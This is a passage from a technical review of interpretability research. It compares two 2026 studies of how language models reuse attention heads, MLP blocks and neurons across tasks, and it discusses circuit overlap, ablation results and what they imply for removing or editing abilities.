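Attention heads found with artificial prompts can also affect performance on tasks in ordinary language. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long sequences of repeated letters and selected eight heads through which the letter counts affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave it 16 short reports in English and asked whether more of them supported one state (such as "the item is open") than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. The answer in both tasks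 is "yes" or "no", so the heads may help produce that kind of answer rather than weigh evidence. A comparison with heads selected on an unrelated yes-or-no task could rule this out, but the comparison with random heads can't.

### From single inputs to a task's circuit

Li and Subramani made comparisons with other tasks the centre of their study. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Their five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have between 2.6 and 4 billion weights. The main analysis has five steps:

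1. Score every part on each of 1,000 inputs and keep the top 10%. This gives one circuit per input.
2. Keep the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. They form the task's circuit.
3. Calculate how much of each input's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and average over the inputs.
4. Ablate the task's circuit on 200 new inputs. Compare the damage with that from a matched random set of parts outside the circuit.
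5. Ablate the circuits of the other five tasks and measure the damage to the first task.

Suppose a task has only four inputs, with the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, C, F}. A appears four times, B three times and C twice, so the task's circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers all of the first input's circuit and two thirds of each of the others, for an average of 75%. Li and Subramani call this average "reuse", but it measures how consistently a single task uses the same parts, not whether different tasks share them.

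Step 4 gives a necessity score. If accuracy is 100% in the intact model, 80% after the random ablation and 30% after ablation of the circuit, necessity is (80 − 30)/100, or 0.5. Step 5 gives the specificity gap:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

$\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. If removing addition's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 68 points on average, the gap is only 2 points. Addition's circuit is then important for addition but hardly specific to it.

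The table gives the results for both part sizes and both scoring methods. Recurrence is the median over models and tasks, and the other columns are averages.

| Parts | Scoring method | Recurrence across inputs | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
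| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Heads and blocks recur across inputs but are not specific to a task, while neurons are specific but rarely recur. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar results. Neurons still recur more often than they would by chance. If each input's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, a given neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits and almost never in 500, so the task's circuit would be empty.

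Parts can recur often across tasks even when the model performs poorly on those tasks. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Heads and blocks recurred most within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to chance on most of the tasks. Parts that recur this early may do something that almost any text requires.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the circuits of heads and blocks found by integrated gradients and by relevance patching had an average overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.23. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more when the same method found them, with an average of 0.56 for integrated gradients and about 0.38 for relevance patching. Someone comparing two papers that used different scoring methods could therefore mistake one mechanism for two.

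### Why large parts look shared

The specificity gap for heads and blocks is small partly because a circuit can include nearly all of a model's MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 parts. With integrated gradients, the blocks score highest, and the addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model can hardly do anything without its MLP blocks, so removing such a circuit would damage almost every task, however specialized the neurons inside the blocks were. The random comparison also can't be exact in Gemma, because only two MLP blocks are outside the circuit.

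The measured overlap between two tasks can depend heavily on the size of the parts being compared. Suppose a model has ten blocks of 1,000 neurons. One task uses ten neurons in each of the first eight blocks, and a second task uses ten different neurons in each of the same blocks. The overlap is 0 if we compare neurons and 1 if we compare blocks. Removing the first task's blocks would remove 8,000 neurons, though only 80 of them matter for that task.

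This doesn't explain everything, because relevance patching selects fewer MLP blocks and the gap was still only 5.4 points. But the circuits it found were barely more important than random parts, so there was less damage to compare.

Some large parts are more specific to one task. Li and Subramani also formed stricter circuits from only the parts that appeared for every input, then removed the parts that a second task didn't share. Removing addition's unshared parts eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

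All six tasks' circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, although each circuit has roughly 30 to 45 heads. One of the three shared heads puts most of its attention on the start of the text, as heads commonly do when there is nothing to retrieve. Another puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in logic problems and 47% on the names in the name task. This head seems to attend to whatever the question is about, so it might be a case of useful reuse. However, attention patterns don't show what information it passes on, and the layer-16 head that Yang and colleagues studied passes on different content in different tasks.

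Measuring overlap by intersection over union (IoU) can make tasks look more separate than they are when their circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's neuron circuit for ARC Challenge has about 173 neurons, while the one for questions about colours has about 6,870. Even if the larger circuit contained the whole of the smaller one, their IoU would be only 0.025. On average, another task's circuit contains 63 of the 173 ARC Challenge neurons, or 36%, compared with about 1% by chance. This average includes the closely related ARC Easy, however.

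### The same neurons within a domain

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights, use for 46 tasks. They wanted to know whether language models divide their abilities as the human brain does, with separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. They assigned each task to one of these domains, though many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scans.

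The eight language tasks include subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The 20 formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. The nine physical tasks include questions such as whether an object floats or sinks, and the nine social tasks include questions such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers kept only pairs where the model got both answers right, and only tasks where this happened at least 60% of the time.

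They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token before the answer, summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. This left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. These are raw overlaps, which they normalized only for a diagram.

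If two sets are the same size, the fraction of each set that they share is 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). An IoU of 12.9% therefore means that two tasks share about 23% of their neurons, and an IoU of 3.0% means about 6%. So even tasks from the same domain mostly depend on different neurons.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with other cutoffs. The last column follows from the formula for chance overlap given earlier:

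| Neurons kept per task | Same domain | Different domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

With the main cutoff of 0.1%, the neurons selected for tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. The selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but not enough to explain this. Even if they all came from the same quarter of the layers, the expected overlap would be only 0.2%. So although tasks share less across domains than within them, the domains are far from independent. Overlap within a domain is more than five times the overlap between domains at a cutoff of 0.05%, but only 1.4 times at 5%.

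### Ablating one task's neurons during another task

To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% for one task and replaced their activations while the model performed a different task. The replacement values came from the other prompt in the second task's pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. Averaging over each model first gives 23.5% and 2.7%. The results by domain were:

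| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains and has the most influence on the average of 25.9%. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1%. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy drops was not statistically significant.

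The size of these drops also depends on the replacement values. Values from the other prompt carry information about a wrong answer, so they can push the model toward that answer as well as remove information. In Qwen2.5-32B, they lowered within-domain accuracy by 32.9% on formal tasks, 19.6% on language tasks and 14.9% on physical tasks. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered it by only 8.0%, 6.2% and 1.8%, so the model depends on these neurons much less than the larger drops suggest. The difference between domains remained with average values, since accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by only about 0.6%.

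### GPT-2 and the vocabulary of the prompts

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons might overlap for that reason alone. Han and colleagues first checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. The model got both answers right on 77% of the language pairs, compared with 3% to 9% in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance in those domains because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts.

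Overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but the difference was small relative to how much the overlaps varied. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. The prompts alone therefore don't produce the three separate reasoning domains in every model. But GPT-2 hardly reacted to the changes in the reasoning prompts, so the attribution scores had little to detect. A better comparison would be a model similar in size to the main six that understood the prompts but failed the tasks, if one existed.

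The second check measured the similarity of the prompts. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, and again by each of several measures of prompt similarity. They compared the clusters with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index (1 for a perfect match). Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which used a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and a count of shared words scored 0.12. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure of prompt similarity, but the effect was less than half as large when they controlled for the sentence model's measure as when they controlled for any of the others.

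These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Arithmetic tasks and many of the programming tasks end in a number, and the neurons were scored just before the answer. Neurons that make the model more likely to output a number could be important for all of these tasks even if the calculations have nothing in common. Pairs of tasks from the same domain that need different kinds of answer, such as arithmetic and yes-or-no logic problems, could be used to test this. Format is another possible cause, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

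### Language and reasoning in other studies

Earlier work found clearer evidence of separate parts for language than for reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a brain-imaging method called a localizer, which selects units that respond more strongly to one kind of input than to a contrasting kind. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), ablating the language units significantly impaired performance on language tasks. Han and colleagues describe the results for reasoning as mixed.

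A localizer selects units by how they respond to inputs, so it can select units that respond to a kind of problem but don't help solve it. Attribution scores also account for the effect on the answer, which could explain why Han and colleagues found clearer separation between kinds of reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* ablates the least active units as well as random ones, which helps test whether strong responses indicate importance.

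*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* distinguishes formal tasks, which test linguistic rules, from functional tasks, which require abilities such as reasoning or recalling facts. The distinction comes from neuroscience. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal competence as the computations that humans perform in the brain's language network.

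Across five models, circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with circuits for functional tasks, as expected if language were handled separately. But circuits for different formal tasks also shared few parts with each other, so the overlap results gave no evidence of a single language network. Formal and functional tasks separated only in the test described earlier, where circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind. A circuit can apparently perform another circuit's task to some degree even when the two share few parts.

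Han and colleagues' language tasks overlapped with each other by 9.9% on average, ten times their overlap with other domains. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference between the studies. Five of the eight language tasks test some form of agreement, and three of those test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those". Overlap among these tasks fits the claim in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), but is weaker evidence for a network that handles language in general.

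### How far the two 2026 studies conflict

At first sight, Li and Subramani and Han and colleagues reach opposite conclusions. The first study warns that circuits are often not specific to a task, and the second reports a modular organization. The warning about specificity applies to heads and blocks, however, while the modular organization is among neurons. The studies also differ in other ways:

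| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | heads and MLP blocks, or MLP neurons | MLP neurons |
| Cutoff | top 10% for each input | top 0.1% for each task |
| Pooling of inputs | parts chosen for at least half of the inputs | scores added over all inputs |
| Positions scored | all tokens | last token before the answer |
| Tasks | 6, mostly unrelated | 46 in four domains |
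| Model size | 2.6 to 4 billion weights | 24 to 123 billion weights |
| Main comparison | a task's own circuit and those of other tasks | tasks in the same domain and in other domains |

Both studies found that, at the level of neurons, unrelated tasks depend on mostly different neurons and closely related tasks share more. The two ARC tasks, the most closely related of the six, had neuron circuits with an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56, depending on the model. No other pair exceeded 0.19.

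Some of the remaining disagreement is about wording. Li and Subramani say that neuron circuits with an IoU of up to 0.19 barely overlap, while Han and colleagues call an average of 0.129 substantial. An IoU of 0.19 is small compared with 0.56 for heads and blocks, and 0.129 is large compared with 0.03 for tasks from different domains.

The results for neurons help explain the results for whole blocks. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so they would probably have found heavy sharing across domains if they had scored MLP blocks instead. They didn't score attention heads, so their study can't confirm or contradict the reuse that Merullo and colleagues found.

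The two studies' cutoffs are closer than they look. Li and Subramani start with 10% of the neurons for each input, but few of these recur across inputs, so the average task circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 2,240 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. The closest cutoff in the other study is 1%, where the overlap was 9.8% within domains and 4.7% between them.

The two ways of pooling inputs can select different neurons. Suppose one neuron scores 8 on 100 of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.5 on every input, just enough to put it in the top 10% each time. Adding up the scores gives 800 for the first neuron and 500 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Requiring a neuron to appear in at least half of the circuits keeps the second and drops the first.

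Pooling by addition can therefore produce a clear set of neurons for a task even if different inputs use different ones, so it is unclear whether the neurons that Han and colleagues found would recur any more often than those of Li and Subramani. An analyst could find out by splitting each task's prompts in half, selecting neurons from each half, and comparing the two sets. Their overlap would also give the highest overlap to expect between tasks, as the repeated masks described earlier did.

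Requiring parts to recur can discard the parts that determine the answer. In the name task, ablating the neurons that recurred left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B when they used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred did no harm, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

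Model size could matter too. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models might have room for circuits that are both stable and specific. Among the six larger models, which have 24 to 123 billion weights, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them ranged from 3.5 to 5.9, with no clear trend by size. Running both analyses on one model, with the same tasks, would most directly test whether size explains any of the difference.

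### Removing or editing one ability

Given these results, removing a whole MLP block is a poor way to remove a single ability, because almost every other ability would suffer. Li and Subramani apply the same warning to methods that edit a fact by changing a particular weight matrix, since many tasks may depend on that matrix. However, a small edit leaves most of what the matrix does intact, so the damage from removing a whole block probably overstates the risk of editing. Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in activation space.

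Neurons are a better target, but removing more of an ability also does more damage elsewhere. Han and colleagues measured this in Qwen2.5-32B, again replacing activations with those from the other prompt in each pair:

| Neurons replaced | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 29.0% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 43.0% | 16.6% |

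Even with 5% of the neurons replaced, the average task in the same domain keeps more than half of its accuracy, while tasks in other domains lose a sixth of theirs. The first column of drops is measured on other tasks in the same domain, so it also shows the unwanted damage when the aim is to remove only one task. Removing multiplication, for example, might also affect addition and programming. An entire domain may therefore be easier to target than one task within it.

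Han and colleagues showed the effects of such damage on one written answer about an old rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the answer contained grammatical errors but its physics was still correct. Doing the same to the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions but left the grammar intact. The example illustrates the separation well, but one answer isn't enough to tell how often the effects would be this distinct.

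Strengthening an ability may be easier than removing it, because removal requires finding every route to the answer, including routes that only some inputs use, while any part that can influence the ability can be used to strengthen it. Changing just four heads repaired most of GPT-2 Medium's errors on the colour task. Yang and colleagues corrected some failed prompts by inserting stronger activations into the lexical task heads.

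Anyone who tries to remove an ability from a model should test for that ability on new inputs and in several formats, including instructions and examples. A drop in performance on the original prompts could mean only that the model has lost one way of recognizing the task. Testing closely related tasks matters as much as testing unrelated ones, because closely related tasks share the most neurons.
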